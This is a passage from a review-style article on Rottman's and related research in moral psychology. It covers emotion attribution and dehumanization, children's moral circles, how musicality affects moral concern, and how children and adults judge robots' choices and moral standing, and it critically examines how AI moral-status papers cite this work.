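A second group of studies measures dehumanization by asking which emotions people attribute to outgroups. The negative emotions in these studies, such as guilt and remorse, are unpleasant but reflect rather well on the person who feels them. The finding that people attribute these more to their own group as well is therefore weaker evidence of dehumanization than it seemed. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, ran thirteen experiments with 1,690 participants. With the usual emotions, they broadly reproduced the earlier results. When they included human emotions that reflect badly on a person, such as contempt and schadenfreude, participants attributed more of these to the outgroup.

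In one experiment, participants guessed how many dots were on a screen and were then told that they were "spatial-estimators" or "object-estimators". Even though these groups had no history, participants attributed more of the unkind human emotions to the other group than to their own.

Intergroup preference confounds much of the research on infrahumanization. Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, examined 152 studies that compared uniquely human emotions with emotions that other animals share. In 79.6% of them, the uniquely human emotions were also kinder.

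Not everyone accepts the criticism. *Dehumanization after all* is a published reply to the experiments on traits, and the psychologist Jeroen Vaes, whom Bunce and colleagues quote, argues that far more studies have found dehumanization beyond prejudice than Enock and colleagues admit. One of the critics' own results could also be used against them. Participants consistently rated the outgroup as less evolved on a row of silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. Enock and colleagues used this to show that they had picked groups for which dehumanization ought to appear, but a defender could answer that it had appeared. However, placing political opponents nearer the apes is also an obvious way to insult them, so the silhouettes may have the same flaw as the compliments.

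The objection applies only to the claim that tree-huggers dehumanize outgroups. It does not affect the finding that over a third of participants valued nature over outgroups, or the finding about equal totals, because both concern ratings of moral worth. Nor does it affect the finding that tree-huggers tend to see more mind in animals.

Even there it applies indirectly, because Enock and colleagues tested traits and emotions and left to future research the claim that people deny outgroups mental states. Rottman and colleagues measured mental capacities. Saying that someone has self-control is praise, but saying that they can feel pain hardly is. If tree-huggers also thought outgroup members less capable of plotting or bearing a grudge, dislike would be a poor explanation for the lower ratings. Until someone tests this, it is safer to conclude that tree-huggers attribute fewer mental capacities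 to outgroups, not that they see them as less human. The study of political disgust had raised a similar doubt about the word "disgusting".

### Children's moral circles

The 2021 paper questioned whether concern for nature is the last stage in the growth of a moral circle, and research on children raises doubts about whether the circle always grows. In *When development constricts our moral circle*, a Perspective article in Nature Human Behaviour, Marshall and Wilks (2025) argue that in several domains younger children start with a wider circle than older children and adults. Younger children are more likely to judge that a being deserves help or protection even if it is socially or physically distant from them, or belongs to a distant species. Marshall and Wilks make no claim about how wide children's concern ought to be.

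If young children already care about strangers and animals, at least in some domains, psychologists need to explain what makes them stop as well as what teaches people to care. Rottman's earlier experiments suggest one possible cause, because if adults can teach children that new things are wrong, they might also be able to teach them that some beings matter less. Those experiments did not test this, and children may also work some of it out for themselves as they learn that helping one being can mean neglecting another.

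Part of the difference between ages could come from the questions. A six-year-old can agree that a faraway stranger deserves help without giving anything up, and may not consider the sacrifice that helping would involve. An adult may consider it even when nobody mentions it. It would be useful to know whether younger children still show wider concern when they have only a few stickers to give away, as in the lab's fairness studies.

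### Musical animals, people and androids

The tree-hugger studies found that mind attribution and moral worth go together, but did not test whether changing one affected the other. Rottman's work with Adena Schachner, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, came closer to such a test. *How musicality changes moral consideration* reports four experiments with 550 participants. Participants judged it more wrong to harm an animal or person described as able and motivated to engage with music than to harm a similar one described as unmusical or given no relevant description. They also judged it less wrong to harm a person described as unmusical than one whose musicality went unmentioned. The participants' own musicality made no difference.

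The researchers proposed that people think it is more wrong to harm musical beings because they take musicality as a sign of intelligence and emotional sensitivity. Participants did associate musicality with both, and these perceptions partially mediated its effect on how wrong they judged the harm to be.

The experiments are good evidence that learning about musicality changes moral judgments, because the researchers controlled what participants heard. The evidence for the proposed explanation is weaker, since participants may have rated musical beings as intelligent and sensitive because they already liked them. Enock and colleagues' objection to measures of dehumanization applies here too, since intelligence and emotional sensitivity are flattering traits. An experiment could address this by describing an animal with an equally complex but unattractive mental life, such as one that schemes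 against a rival, and testing whether participants also judge it more wrong to harm.

Schachner later extended the work to machines, without Rottman. In *Perceived musicality in an android increases positive social attributions*, Lin and Schachner (2025) studied how people judge a humanlike robot that seems to enjoy music. Robots that look almost human can make people uneasy, and musicality might have added to this. In the first experiment, 192 participants rated an android that moved in time with music, out of time with it, or without any music. In the second, 160 participants saw the android move with or without headphones, and the headphones implied that it was listening to something participants could not hear.

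In both experiments, people rated the more musical android as warmer and more competent, and felt less uncomfortable with it. The headphones rule out the possibility that hearing a tune simply put participants in a better mood. But Lin and Schachner measured social impressions and did not ask whether it would be wrong to harm the android. People may find a machine warm and competent and still see nothing wrong with switching it off or breaking it.

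## Studies of how children and adults judge robots, 2019–2024

Rottman's own research on robots first examined beliefs about choice rather than moral worth. The two are related because people are more willing to hold an agent responsible, or to think it deserves rights, if they believe it can choose what it does. Psychologists who study beliefs about free will lack a good comparison because people find it hard to imagine that a person had no choice about an ordinary action. People can more easily imagine this of a robot, because an experimenter can say that somebody programmed it.

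The work grew out of an undergraduate project. According to the Developing Moral Values Lab, Rottman and the psychologist Lauren Howard supervised Teresa Flanagan's independent study of whether children attribute free will to robots.

### Robovie and Billy

In *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Flanagan, Rottman and Howard tested 32 children aged 5 to 7. Half watched videos of Robovie, a preprogrammed humanoid toy about 35 centimetres tall, and half watched videos of Billy, a boy of about their own age. A narrator explained that Robovie was programmed to play science games, or that Billy played them because his parents were scientists. Both groups heard that the character only ever played the science game, even when there were other games in the room.

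The children then predicted whether he would play the science game or a history game when nothing interfered, when playing the science game would hurt another person's feelings, and when the science game was broken. After each prediction, the experimenter asked whether he "chose to" or "had to" play that game.

The prediction shows whether a child expects the robot to depart from its routine when there is a reason to. The second question measures choice attribution, the judgment that an agent chose to do something and did not have to do it. These measures are separate because a child could expect Robovie to switch games and still think the robot had no choice.

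The paper gives test statistics and not counts, but with 16 children in each group the statistics imply these numbers:

| Situation | Predicted the science game: Billy | Predicted the science game: Robovie | Said "chose to": Billy | Said "chose to": Robovie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing interferes | 15 or 16 | 15 or 16 | 11 | 10 |
| The game would hurt someone's feelings | 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| The game is broken | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 |

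Children's predictions for the robot and the boy differed only in the moral case (r = .42). Flanagan and colleagues had expected this difference, but they had also expected children to think the robot more likely than the boy to stick with a broken game, and children did not. So the children doubted whether a robot would change its behaviour for the sake of someone's feelings, but they did not think it must follow its program whatever happens. Flanagan and colleagues suggested that children may have thought Robovie did not care about moral reasons or could not recognise them. These children were undecided as a group, since 7 out of 16 is close to an even split.

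The number of "chose to" answers for Robovie and Billy never differed by more than one. Flanagan and colleagues concluded that children tended to judge the robot as having about as much freedom of choice as the boy. This is weak evidence for similarity because the sample was so small. When nothing interfered, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 39 percentage points in Billy's favour to about 27 in Robovie's. If two-thirds of all children believed Billy had a choice and only one-third believed Robovie did, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

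There is also some doubt about how well the question worked. Only 11 of 16 children said that Billy chose his game when nothing interfered, which surprised the researchers. If some children were guessing, the two groups would have looked more alike than they were. They were not all guessing, since nearly all of them said "had to" when the game was broken. In the moral case, the two groups were also partly answering about different games, because nearly every child who watched Billy had predicted a switch to the history game, while almost half of those who watched Robovie had predicted no switch.

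Flanagan and colleagues went further and suggested that compatibilism, the philosophical view that choice can exist in a fully determined universe, may be intuitive even to children. But 10 of the 16 children said that a programmed robot chose its game, which is not reliably different from chance. The researchers also acknowledged that they did not fully know how the children understood the word "programmed".

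### Where adults and children part

The same three researchers published a longer version, *Constrained Choice* (2021), in the journal *Cognitive Science*. *Constrained Choice* compared 5- to 7-year-olds with adults and included a measure of agency. In morally neutral situations, children again attributed about as much free choice to the robot as to the human child, while adults attributed more to the human. In moral situations, both age groups considered the robot's actions more constrained than the human's.

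Like adults, young children treated robots and people differently when moral considerations were involved. However, the phrase "more constrained" is ambiguous. It could mean that participants expected a robot to keep to its program, or that they thought it could not have done otherwise. The 2019 abstract used almost the same words for a difference that appeared only in the predictions.

Flanagan continued to study the subject at Cornell University. In *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (2022), Flanagan and Kushnir explored whether children's developing ideas of agency and free will extend to robots that look, talk and act like agents.

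### Whether it is wrong to hurt a robot

In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom asked directly about moral concern for robots, which a person can lack even while believing that robots make choices. In their first two experiments, 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 adults heard about a boy who pushed someone over and called someone a mean name. Depending on the condition, the victim was another boy, a robot or a toy bear. Participants rated the victim's mental capacities and how much it was hurt on a scale from 0 to 3.

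| Average rating | Children: boy | Children: robot | Children: toy bear | Adults: boy | Adults: robot | Adults: toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| How much it was hurt | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The agency ratings, which came from a larger sample, give some support to the 2019 paper's conclusion. Children rated the robot's agency almost as highly as the boy's, while adults saw a clear difference. But the agency questions covered self-control, memory, communication and planning, and someone can attribute all of these to a machine without thinking it has free choice.

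Children and adults differed most over whether a robot can feel. Adults rated the robot about the same as the toy bear, both for feeling and for being hurt. Children thought the robot felt less than the boy did, but still a good deal. They also thought that mistreating a robot deserved about as much punishment as mistreating a boy.

In the third experiment, Reinecke and colleagues looked for the age at which this changes. They asked 148 children aged 5 to 10 whether it was "okay" to do these things to each victim. Older children thought mistreating the robot was more acceptable, relative to mistreating the boy, than younger children did. They also attributed less agency and, especially, less experience to the robot. The experience children attributed to a victim predicted their moral judgments better than the agency they attributed to it (β = 0.24 compared with 0.13). Reinecke and colleagues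 acknowledged that they could not tell whether children thought the robot mattered for its own sake. Children may have objected partly for other reasons, such as the robot's usefulness to somebody.

The decline is consistent with Marshall and Wilks's argument that the moral circle can shrink during childhood. In the fourth experiment, children could show concern for the robot by giving up tokens that they could otherwise exchange for a prize. Each of 151 children had four tokens to divide with a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock in turn. Relative to what they gave the boy, older children gave less to the robot, the bear and the rock than younger children did, although the result for the robot was only just statistically significant (p < .047).

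So younger children seem to show wider concern even when they have to give up something small. Their generosity is harder to interpret, because some children gave tokens to the rock, and average gifts to the robot, the bear and the boy did not differ significantly. The children also decided in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous, and some may have been playing along. The experiments are good evidence that older children treat robots less like people, but weaker evidence that five-year-olds sincerely believe a robot can be wronged.

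### Judgments of sexual assault against robots

Anastasiia Grigoreva, who had worked on the lab's studies of disgust, also began a project on robots as an undergraduate. It led to *When does "no" mean no?* (2024), by Grigoreva, Rottman and Arber Tasimi, which reports four preregistered experiments with 2,104 American adults. The researchers wanted to know how a victim's characteristics affect people's judgments of sexual assault. They used robots because an experimenter can give an invented robot one humanlike attribute at a time, which is much harder with a description of a person.

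The first two experiments varied the robot's mental capacities. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reports that they had 790 and 389 participants, respectively, in *Victim characteristics sway moral views on sexual assault of sex robots*, a summary for the news site PsyPost. Participants read about a robot with humanlike agency, one with humanlike experience, or one described in mechanical terms. They assigned more blame and punishment to the perpetrator if the robot had either mental capacity.

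In the second experiment, participants rated a robot with mental capacities as easier to harm, and these ratings fully mediated the effect, meaning that they statistically accounted for the additional blame. In the first experiment, the robot's perceived capacity to consent was also a mediator. This pattern, reported in a paper that Rottman co-wrote, is what Kurt Gray's theory of moral judgment would predict. But like Gray's own mediation evidence, it does not show whether participants saw the robot as vulnerable before or after they condemned the assault.

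It is less obvious why agency should matter, since psychologists usually connect agency with responsibility and experience with protection from harm. Perhaps people who read that a robot can plan assume that it can also feel. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues found something like this in experiments with 2,702 participants, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2026). People who read that an AI was autonomous also thought it more sentient, although describing an AI as sentient increased moral consideration more than describing it as autonomous did.

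The third experiment, with 532 participants, varied the robot's function. People assigned less blame and punishment if the robot's purpose was sexual than if it was social. The fourth, with 393 participants, compared assaults on robots with assaults on human sex workers, and varied whether the perpetrator had paid for sex. Participants judged assaults on humans more harshly overall. They were more lenient when the perpetrator had paid, for both kinds of victim, but payment made more difference for robots.

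One explanation for this last result is that people regard a robot someone has paid for as property. Another is that condemnation of assaults on humans was already near the top of the scale and had less room to vary. Grigoreva and colleagues also cautioned that participants may not have taken stories about robots as seriously as real events. That matters because the purpose of using robots was to apply the results to human victims.

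### Citations in research on AI

Researchers who study the moral standing of AI have cited two of Rottman's 2021 papers, *Constrained Choice* and the tree-hugger paper. The citations do not always match what those papers measured.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, ran a conjoint experiment, a method from marketing research that estimates how much each feature of a product affects people's choices. Their 1,163 American participants each saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which being in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. For each participant, the descriptions varied at random on seven features from a list of 11. The table shows how much some of these features raised the chance that participants would choose a being, compared with one that lacked the feature entirely.

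| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions to a great extent | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | 17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body | 15.9 |
| Behaves autonomously to a great extent | 10.6 |

Participants were also less likely to choose an AI made for entertainment, business or scientific experiments than one made for companionship, which resembles the effect of function in Grigoreva and colleagues' third experiment. But participants had to choose one being from every pair, even if they saw nothing wrong with harming either. The results therefore show which AIs people care about more, but not how many people care about AIs at all.

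Ladak and colleagues write that most people do not yet explicitly think of AIs as subjects of moral consideration, citing the tree-hugger paper by Rottman and colleagues and a study of attitudes to AI by Pauketat and Anthis. The tree-hugger paper's abstract does not mention AI. Unless the questionnaires included an item on robots that the abstract leaves out, the paper is not evidence about AI. The claim may still be right, since Pauketat and Anthis did study AI.

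Ladak and colleagues cite *Constrained Choice* for the claim that children gave more moral consideration to robots they judged more morally responsible. The paper's abstract lists measures of agency, predicted actions and choice, but not moral consideration, so the citation looks like a mistake. The apparent mistake matters little, because Ladak and colleagues used the citation to support a prediction about moral judgment that their own experiment confirmed.

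Their result suggests a connection with the 2019 study. If people care most about AIs that act morally, doubting that a robot would spare someone's feelings could be a reason not to care about it. Neither experiment tested this, which would require children to judge both how a robot will behave and whether hurting it is wrong.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI systems already had subjective experience, the ability to perceive and feel from a first-person point of view. Support for protecting the welfare of AI systems, even if they had subjective experience, was much lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Dreksler and colleagues call this consistent with earlier research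 and cite "Rottman et al., 2021", evidently the tree-hugger paper, which supports the part of the comparison about nature but apparently not the part about AI.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) likewise cites "Rottman et al., 2021" among its sources on how far people think AIs can be treated rightly or wrongly. All three papers may cite the tree-hugger study as a general reference on the moral circle, which would be reasonable, but readers who consult it for data on AI will probably find none.

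The tree-hugger study would be more useful to these researchers for its method. A survey could compare how much concern each participant has for AIs, animals and human outgroups. This would show whether people who care about AIs also care more about other beings, or whether some put AIs ahead of other people.

### Public statements on AI

Rottman does not appear to have taken a public position on AI risk, on alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as people intend) or on the moral status of AI. The lab's website and the profiles published by Franklin & Marshall College and Penn State contain no such statement, and AI is not among the lab's current research questions. Rottman teaches a course called Minds, Machines, and Morals, which the college describes as a general introduction to cognitive science and moral psychology. Rottman may have commented on these topics elsewhere, including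 in articles for Psychology Today and Scientific American.

The experiments measure what participants believe, so they also do not show whether Rottman himself thinks robots can be wronged. A psychologist need not think a robot was wronged to study why people blame someone for assaulting it.
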